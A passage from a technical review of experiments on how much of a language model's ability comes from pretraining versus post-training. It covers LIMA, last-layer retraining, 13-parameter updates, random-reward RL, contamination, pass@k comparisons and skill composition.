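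For most of the models, knowledge of algorithms does seem tied to familiar notation, but the best result counts against the paper's conclusion. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL after pretraining, copied a string correctly 95% of the time in the eight-command language, while GPT-4o never did. Given ten examples, o1 printed the right word 65% of the time and GPT-4o 13%. o1 still sorted a list correctly only 1% of the time, but if prediction had given models bad habits they couldn't unlearn, RL applied afterwards shouldn't have helped this much. All six models date from 2024, so their failures are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

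A second experiment trained agents to play Go on a small board. One agent learned from reward alone, while others first copied expert games and then switched to RL, with a penalty for straying from what they had copied. The agent trained on reward alone won 92% of its games against an opponent with a strong penalty and 66% against one with a weaker penalty. Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, both methods could play equally well, so the experiment mostly measures how much the penalty weakens play. They argue that language models need the penalty because, without it, the models drift into nonsense that scores well. Go also suits learning from reward unusually well, as AlphaZero's success showed.

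The third experiment didn't test pretraining, because it started with a small Qwen language model that had already been pretrained on text. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. It initially got 89% of new questions right, and RL raised this to 93%. When the researchers first trained it to reproduce answers without working and then applied RL, it got every training question right but only 80% of the new ones. This is good evidence against teaching answers without working, but the model that scored 93% had also learned from text prediction first.

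Han and colleagues do not train a language model from scratch on reward in any of the paper's experiments. They say that doing so directly is infeasible because a random string of words almost never solves a task. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, gradually increasing the difficulty, and moving to language later. They would keep facts in an external memory so that the network could specialise in reasoning.

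They also discuss several objections. RL has to generate its own data, which is expensive, and the artificial tasks might be too narrow to help with language. Reasoning and knowledge may also not be fully separable. For example, someone who chooses a porcelain cup over a metal one for very hot coffee might be working out what would happen or just remembering it.

Two of the paper's authors later worked on the cellular-automata study, which tried part of this plan. The study first trained models on artificial data, still using next-token prediction, and this helped them learn language afterward. The result supports starting with structured data, but it gives no reason to think that the early training needs a reward.

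### Removing one subject

Leaving some text out of pretraining should show what only that text provides. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on areas of biology that could be misused, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models lacked knowledge of those areas, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

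The models' general skills developed well enough without that subject, but didn't let them reconstruct its facts. The same must be true, on a larger scale, of a model trained only on automata. It might become very good at spotting rules, but it couldn't learn from any arrangement of coloured cells what a contract is or when a court would enforce one.

### Structure, content and the loss

Training on data that has structure but no meaning can teach a network to look back for a matching item, keep track of nesting and infer a rule from examples. The network then learns from text faster and ends up performing somewhat better. It can learn facts, the meanings of words and the conventions of human life only from data that contain them. The loss determines which parts of the data are worth learning, but among losses for predicting text, the choice of loss seems to matter less than the text. Nobody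 knows how training a language model with a reward from the start would compare, because nobody has found a practical way to run that experiment.

The arbitrary-objective claim is too strong if it means that models learn nothing from a pointless target. Image networks trained on random labels learned something about photographs, and training language models to predict coloured squares prepared them for English. In both cases the network had frequent feedback and richly structured data, which a paperclip count doesn't provide.

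This pretraining gave the models only a head start, as the language models still had to be trained on text to become useful, and the image networks still needed real labels to recognise frogs. Lee and colleagues leave open whether far more artificial data could one day replace most of the text. One reason for caution is that when their automata had more colours, the benefit to language peaked at a moderate amount of training and then levelled off.

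## Experiments with very little post-training and with random rewards

If a model already has an ability when pretraining ends, a little post-training should be enough to bring it out. Researchers have therefore tried minimal or uninformative post-training, such as fine-tuning on a thousand examples, retraining only the last layer, adjusting 13 parameters in a model with billions, and assigning rewards at random. Some of these methods produced large gains, which suggests that the models already had most of the ability. But a gain also looks large when the baseline test understates what the model could already do, and this affects several of the best-known results.

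### A thousand examples

LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment", here meaning post-training, mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples and obtained a strong instruction-following assistant.

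Earlier experiments had mostly tested conversation, where a change of style can make a large difference. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. Relying on GPT-4o's judgement would have led to the conclusion that LIMA's examples were enough for mathematics too.

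Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 7,500 for mathematics. Scores rose roughly as a power law:

score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise the score by 58%. The law can't hold indefinitely, since no score exceeds 100%, but within the range they tested there was no early plateau. Errors of format stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling.

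This refutes the claim that a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence that post-training creates reasoning ability, because the later examples might only make a model apply its existing ability more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues do not rule this out. Models that started out better at a task also stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning.

Another of their results suggests elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. The base model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly. After training on multi-step questions that contained no new facts, it answered 32 correctly. The training must have improved its use of what it already knew, or at least its guessing.

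### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Changing only this layer can make some words more likely, but it does not affect the earlier calculations. Chen, Perin and colleagues used this fact to separate shallow changes from deep ones in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). They trained an adjustment to the last layer of a base Llama 2 model to imitate the finished chat version, and counted whatever the adjusted model gained as superficial.

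The adjustment reproduced the whole improvement in safety. The smaller base model, with 7 billion weights, complied with 66% of harmful requests, while the chat version and the adjusted base model complied with none. The adjustment reproduced only part of the improvement in mathematics. The base model solved 3.7% of GSM8K problems, the adjusted model 14.0% and the chat version 23.0%. The last layer accounted for an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics across this model and a larger one.

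In one of their examples, the models had to find the total price of some pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens. The adjusted model began with "To find the total cost" and calculated the cost of each item correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694. Starting in the right style led the adjusted model to the right method but didn't prevent the arithmetic error.

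So a disposition such as refusing harmful requests can sit in a thin layer on top of a model whose other calculations are unchanged. The 58% is harder to interpret, because an ability may be fully present in a base model but need a change in an earlier layer to bring it out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes this objection and finds that, on GSM8K, other methods score higher than retraining the last layer while adding less information to the model.

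### Measuring the push in bits

That paper also proposes a common measure for all such experiments. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it:

C(task at score δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

A program that solves grade-school maths problems without a pretrained model would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English. A program that can call on a pretrained model can be much shorter. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many complicated tasks if it has access to a pretrained model.

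Nobody can calculate the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, each of which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some consisted mostly of a prompt, others of fine-tuning examples, and others of a small set of extra weights. The researchers used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so their measured length includes only what the model couldn't have predicted.

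The programs were tiny. Without one, the three models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the larger Olmo 3 solved 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of a photograph, raised that to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation.

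A comparison with untrained networks shows that the programs themselves did not contain the ability. On GSM8K, the best score from any program was 1.1% with a randomly initialised copy of the smaller Olmo 3 and 67.6% with the pretrained network. For most of the experiments, the researchers also used pretrained models from before mid-training, the stage when developers add instructions and worked solutions to the data. The 72.2% is therefore unusually good evidence that the main stage of pretraining supplied the ability.

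The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed much larger programs, of about 6 gigabytes, before its score on GSM8K stopped rising at 58.4%. The finished version reached 82.8%, and finished models' scores barely changed with programs longer than 10,000 bits. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with a short program. But the developers had included practice material for GSM8K in post-training, which probably explains part of the difference, and none of the programs raised the pretrained model's score by the remaining 24 points.

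### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the smallest change to the weights. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with more than 7 billion weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes all of these and adds a correction to each weight matrix W:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share, so the correction can do little more than recombine what each layer already does.

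When RL trained only 13 parameters, the model solved 91% of GSM8K, compared with 83% when SFT trained the same 13. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Morris and colleagues give an explanation similar to Millidge's, that SFT needs more trained parameters because much of what the model learns from an example answer is irrelevant to success.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little to contain the rules of arithmetic. But the size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76% and its results table gives 88.2%. RL with 13 numbers therefore added either 15 points or about 3. In the table, 76.0% is the score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights. If 88.2% is correct, SFT with 13 numbers made the model worse.

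The gain is clearer on harder tests. Averaged over six sets of maths problems, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. The 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, although Morris and colleagues took the 40.3% and 55.2% figures from another group's paper and may have tested slightly differently.

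The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so these results don't isolate pretraining. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the gain from training all the weights, compared with 87% in the instruction-tuned model. Training 392 numbers recovered 70% in the base model. Llama models responded less than Qwen models and barely improved when trained with fewer than five numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have contained similar problems.

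### Rewards by coin toss

A reward can also be uninformative no matter how many weights it changes. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
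| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the expected box | 13.8 points |

The wrong answers were ones the model tended to give. Shao and colleagues suspect that rewarding them helped because many were close to the truth, so most of the reasoning behind them was sound. That explanation doesn't apply to the random rewards, which worked about as well when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, and did nothing when the chance was zero.

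Random rewards usually failed to improve other model families. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code and then making up the output, because it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave 10.816653826391969 as the program's output, and correctly answered 3√13. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Across the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

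Part of this effect appeared without any training. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but reduced a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without it, and nearly all its gain came from no longer using code. RL mostly moved each model towards the method it was already better at.

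Correct rewards seem to have done more than this. They too increased the use of code at first, but its use later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

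### Three explanations

Random rewards should cancel out over many attempts, since they reward and penalise every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the token's current probability in either direction, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the training signal stops. A token at 90% would reach its upper limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its rises. But penalties can hit the lower limit for both tokens. On balance, random rewards then favour whatever the model already does often, which for Qwen2.5-Math was writing code. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain over 650 steps, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

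*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gain, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that the strength of the starting model matters instead. If a model is right nine times in ten and a coin toss decides each reward, only one attempt in 20 is a wrong answer that gets rewarded, so random rewards do little harm. But as Shao and colleagues point out, most of the answers the coin toss penalises are also correct. A high success rate may explain why training did no damage, but something else has to produce the improvement.

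Another possibility is that the model's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given a problem's opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7.

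The benchmarks' release dates are consistent with contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 in this way, but none from AIME 2025 or from LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model. Contamination of MATH-500 is therefore almost certain, but the test doesn't measure how much of the gain the contamination caused.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these expressions. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adopts the same hypothesis in its study of the network's internal workings.

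Their experiment doesn't fully exclude the other explanations, because long sums differ from competition problems in more than novelty. A model may solve a competition problem by changing its method, such as by writing code, while a long chain of divisions mainly requires accuracy at every step. Random rewards could fail on the sums because the model had no better method to switch to.

Part of the gain may also come from the way researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the question is in the official chat format. Without that format, the base model already scored about as well as the model after RL, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Shao and colleagues had noticed that even adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could raise the base model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the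 starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results. They argue that RL should at least beat the base model's score with a good prompt, which requires no training.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with faulty rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. More than one explanation could also be true. Clipping could strengthen a common habit, and in a contaminated model that habit could include recalling answers. Under all three explanations, the gain depends on what the model had learned before this training.

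### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use uninformative rewards to study what a model can attain with a given kind and amount of further training, which they call its reachability. If a reward contains no information about which answers are correct, any improvement must come from the model and the questions. They prove a simple version of this, in which a coin toss sets the reward independently of everything else. In that case, replacing the list of correct answers with any other list would not change the course of training.

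They applied the probe to saved copies of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its training, so the size and design of the network stayed the same. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, so the model had probably not memorised the answers.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, 500 steps of RL added only 0.4 points on average with correct rewards and 0.5 with random rewards. Near the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before RL, but correct rewards now added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5% before RL, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

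The comparison between the first two copies is among the clearest evidence for the pretraining claim. Both received the same RL with correct rewards, but only the one with much more pretraining benefited. Its low starting score had reflected almost none of what pretraining contributed. In another pair, both copies started at 3.5%, but with correct rewards one reached 8.5% and the other 55% in their best runs.

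The timing varies between tasks and models. After only 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought OLMo 2 to 97.5% on questions that involved looking up invented facts, but to at most 8.5% on arithmetic. Bansal and colleagues had earlier improved a smaller model's grade-school maths after just 4 billion tokens. When RL starts to work probably depends on the content of the data as well as the amount.

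Mao and colleagues also tested whether the strength of the starting model could explain the effect of random rewards. They collected one set of answers from the copy at the end of pretraining and another from the copy after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained both copies on each set, with identical rewards, in 16 runs per combination. On average, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on the first set and 2.9 on the second, while the later copy gained 4.5 and 13.7. Because both copies were trained on the same answers and rewards, the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident can't explain the difference between them.

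Another experiment replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised the score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With the instruction removed too, no run scored above 23%. The instruction alone was enough to make the model produce output that random rewards could reinforce.

These results are erratic, though. The 68.5% was the best of 32 runs. Picking the best run uses the correct answers, and choosing one of 32 can supply up to 5 bits of information. Over 12 copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may merely have learned to generate answers more reliably. Even so, their gains on new problems make it hard to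 attribute every success of random rewards to contamination.

### Short changes and long searches

An update of 26 bytes is too small to contain a course in mathematics, and random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. When training with either produces a real gain, most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights. This supports the pretraining claim for grade-school maths and for some competition problems.

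An ability can take few bits to write down and still be hard to reach. A six-digit code takes only 20 bits, but finding it could take a million tries. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, and to find them on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues ran through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, so the model made 90,000 graded attempts. The task-complexity measure has the same limitation, because it counts the length of the finished program and leaves out the data and computation used to find it.

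A small change can also combine skills that the model rarely used together. Suppose a base model can write Python and solve geometry problems, but almost never writes code to solve them. An instruction to combine the two skills would be very short, and the model might then solve problems in a way that the base model would not have found in a million attempts. Whether this counts as elicitation or creation depends on how often the base model succeeded, which can't be inferred from the size of the update. Researchers who dispute what RL adds therefore use pass@k to compare models over many attempts.

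The success of a small update also doesn't limit what a larger one can do. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, training all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 40.0%, while training only 392 parameters raised it to 26.7%. The difference is only four of the test's 30 problems, but it is consistent with the 24 points that no program could recover from the pretrained SmolLM3. Developers of leading models use far more RL than any of these experiments did.

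Rewarding some pretrained models at random, as if by coin toss, improved their mathematics. The ability a model gains while training on a reward can therefore be unrelated to what the reward measures. Neither random rewards nor rewards for correct answers improved the earliest checkpoint of OLMo 2.

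## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Random rewards and 13-parameter updates can only bring out what a model is already able to do. Researchers disagree about whether RL with correct rewards does anything more, partly because "already able" is hard to define. A language model gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so strictly speaking a base model can already produce any proof. Li and Liu therefore define a model's "accessible support" as what it can produce within a practical budget of attempts, search and computation. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and capability creation if it brings new behaviour into the range.

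Whether RL elicits an ability or creates one depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. If the base model finds a certain proof once in 10,000 attempts, a laboratory that can generate 100,000 attempts and check them automatically can find it, but a user who asks twice almost certainly won't. The same training run could then count as elicitation for the laboratory and as creation for the user, so a claim that RL does one or the other is incomplete without a number of attempts.

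Whether post-training adds new behaviour or makes existing behaviour more common doesn't depend only on whether the method is SFT or RL. SFT can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself if the example answers it imitates came from a stronger model. If training keeps the model close to its starting point, RL may only make existing behaviour more common.

### How far a reward can move a probability

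As noted earlier, when RL includes a penalty for leaving the base model, the best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. A short derivation shows why. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

sum of q(y) × R(y) − β × sum of q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the divergence from the base model. At the best q, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to q(y) gives its worth:

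R(y) − β × log(q(y)/p(y)) − β

Setting this to the same constant for every answer and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose β is 0.1, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reward then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model gave the correct answer with a probability of 0.001, the probability rises to about 0.96. If the probability started at one in a billion, it rises only to about 0.00002, or one success in 45,000 attempts. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, the first change looks like a new ability and the second is too small to detect, although the odds grew by the same factor in both cases.

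Li and Liu use the same formula to explain why behaviour can change suddenly during RL. A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it was. With β at 0.1, an answer that was 1,000 times rarer needs an advantage of more than about 0.69. At 0.6 the common answer is still more likely, but at 0.8 the rare one is about three times as likely as the common one.

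Researchers often set β to zero or close to it. With β at 0.001, the multiplier would be e¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overcome any realistic starting probability. But the formula describes only the best possible result and assumes that training can find it. When β is small, RL is usually limited more by whether the model ever produces a correct answer to reward.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence for elicitation is Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and sometimes more. For mathematics they used base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights. They also tested models on programming and problems with pictures.

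The RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the largest base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During another training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

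Rewarding correct answers can make a model worse at some problems. The same weights serve all problems, so strengthening a method that usually works can crowd out a rarer method that a few problems need. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one within 256 attempts. If RL raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%, its average success rate rises from 1% to about 45%, but its chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls to 2.5%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where RL increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

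The researchers checked whether the base models had reached correct answers by guessing. They read a base model's working on 25 of the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. The RL-trained model had valid solutions for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests, and the results there were similar.

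The base models also gave the RL-trained models' answers a high probability. This suggests that RL selected from answers the base models already tended to give, although the comparison covered only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

Yue and colleagues varied the training setup to test whether a particular setting was responsible. Models trained with six different RL algorithms performed almost alike, and each scored more than 40 points lower on a single attempt than the base model did with 256. Making the trained model's output more varied helped a little, as did generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8, but neither change let it overtake the base model when both were given many attempts. Adding a small penalty for diverging from the base model lowered the score at 128 attempts, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to preserve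 the base model's range.

In this comparison, supervised imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve more than RL did. A Qwen model trained to reproduce long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods and leave open whether a model trained with RL for much longer could overtake its base model.

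### What pass@k can hide

These results depend on pass@k, which can count lucky guesses when k is large. A high pass@256 is also little help to someone who can't tell which of 256 proofs is correct. For that person, raising the success rate from one in 256 attempts to nine in ten is a large improvement, even though it counts as elicitation.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object to the choice of problems. If a base model can already solve most of a benchmark within a few hundred attempts, RL is unlikely to teach it much beyond reliability. The benchmark may also mix problems that need a new skill with problems that don't, and the average score then hides any gain on the first kind. A model might learn to plan a long calculation but still fail because it multiplies badly, so pass@k would show no progress. They use the term "reranking illusion" for the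 resulting impression that RL only reorders existing answers.

### Combining skills the model already has

To avoid these problems, Yuan and colleagues built a task in which they knew exactly what the model had learned before RL. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeated letters and another adds a reversed copy of the string. Applying these two in order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "helooleh".

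The researchers first taught the individual functions to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights by training it on its own correct answers. They then hid the definitions and applied RL, rewarding the model only when its final string was correct. During RL the model practised combinations of some functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others.

RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of three or more stayed near zero. RL on combinations of two raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised combinations that long.

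The gap between this model and its starting point also grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On combinations of five functions, the gap was 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with roughly a thousand. On easy combinations, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it does on ordinary benchmarks.

The kinds of errors the model made also changed. Before RL, in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, the model did not combine the functions at all, for instance applying one and stopping. After RL on pairs of functions, such answers disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

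Both the data and the use of RL seem to have mattered. When Yuan and colleagues repeatedly trained the model to reproduce its own correct answers to two-function problems, it scored only 15% on new problems of that kind, compared with 64% after RL. One possible reason is that RL also makes wrong answers less likely, which training on correct answers alone does not do directly.

A simple calculation shows how RL on short problems could do this. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time, but passes a result on to the next function only 1% of the time. It will solve a two-function problem in 0.8% of attempts, which is often enough for RL to reinforce. It will solve a five-function problem, which requires four handovers, about once in 170 million attempts. If RL on two-function problems raises the chance of each handover to 90%, success on five-function problems rises to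 39%. RL has only elicited a step the model already took occasionally, but for practical purposes it has created the ability to solve longer problems.

The reweighting formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats each question separately and gives the best answer probabilities only for questions used in training. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so a habit that RL strengthens on short problems can carry over to long ones.

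The habit can carry over to a different task. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of this game and the string functions, but used only the string functions in RL. Its accuracy on three-number games rose from about 17% to 35%. A model given the same RL without having learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

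The artificial strings and functions made the experiment clean but also limit what it shows. Llama had almost certainly been trained on a lot of code with nested functions, so RL may have revived a general idea of composition from pretraining and applied it to new material. Skills are also much harder to separate in everyday reasoning.

### When combination fails

In other experiments, practice on separate skills also wasn't enough to teach models to combine them reliably, consistent with the failure of RL on single string functions. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at individual kinds of maths problem, often scoring above 69%, but they usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while RL on separate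 skills did not reliably help with combinations.

Studies disagree more about whether a model must see some combinations before RL begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If SFT had included two-part chains, RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts. If it had not, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes the tension with the string experiment. The results may differ partly because RL in *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three parts, whereas Llama in the string experiment practised pairs, which it could already sometimes solve.

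*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) favours teaching a model basic skills before training it on problems that combine them. In its zero-shot test, a model that learned the basic skills by SFT and then had RL on combined problems scored 36.9%, while a model trained by SFT directly on combined problems scored 10.5%. The second model did better when the test resembled its training data, as one would expect if it had memorised patterns.

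Two problems with the same number of steps can also differ a lot in how easily a model learns to solve them through RL, depending on how the steps fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the kinds of expression a model could build in Countdown during RL. The model learned to use more numbers than it had practised with and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. It mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones such as a − (b × (c + d)), and its ability to build expressions nested on the right stayed fragile.

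In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a Qwen model with 4 billion weights was trained with RL to write programs that simulate moving objects and boxes, and it earned a reward only if a program passed every test. The training seemed to do nothing at first, but the model's success rate jumped sharply after about 200 steps. The model could then combine skills, such as simulating gravity and a moving box, in programs unlike those it had practised. But its success rate stayed near zero on tests that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a special repeating path. *OMEGA* reports a similar failure on maths problems that called for a new strategy.

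These experiments support the view that RL can create new combinations of existing skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, an ICML paper, likewise attributes the success of RL on unfamiliar tasks to recombining familiar steps. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what was in the model's pretraining data. None of this work shows RL creating the skills being combined.

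### Reinforcement learning in the middle of pretraining

Bansal and colleagues tested what RL requires by applying it before pretraining was finished. They trained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies during training. They applied RL directly to some copies, SFT to others, and SFT followed by RL to others.

Direct RL after only 4 billion tokens produced the rise from about 2% to about 18% on grade-school maths problems mentioned earlier. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL, even though the model had never seen a worked solution during post-training. Direct RL also raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. When SFT came first, it raised that share substantially, and RL then lowered it slightly while raising the single-attempt score. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the narrowing,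 rather than RL itself. They suggest that after SFT on the same questions, RL mostly refines solutions the model has already seen.

Bansal and colleagues' conclusion is hard to reconcile with the maths results of Yue and colleagues, whose models went straight from pretraining to RL and still ended up solving a narrower range of problems. The number of attempts may explain the difference, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and base models often overtake RL-trained ones only with more. The commercial base models' pretraining data may also have included many worked solutions, which could have had the same effect as SFT. This second explanation is weaker, because the one-billion-weight model's pretraining data also contained instructions and a lot of mathematics.

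A rise in pass@32 doesn't prove that RL created a new ability either. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of solving it within 32 attempts is 3%. If RL raises its success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 97%, even though the base model could have found the solution in a few thousand attempts. The result does show that RL doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, at least when the model starts out weak.

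RL was less effective on competition problems. RL alone improved the model, but SFT followed by RL scored higher throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a model four times as large on the same data, and separately by adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining. The larger model scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it. The extra data made the gain from RL much larger. In a separate test, increasing the attempts per question during RL from 5 to 64 made little difference to the final scores.

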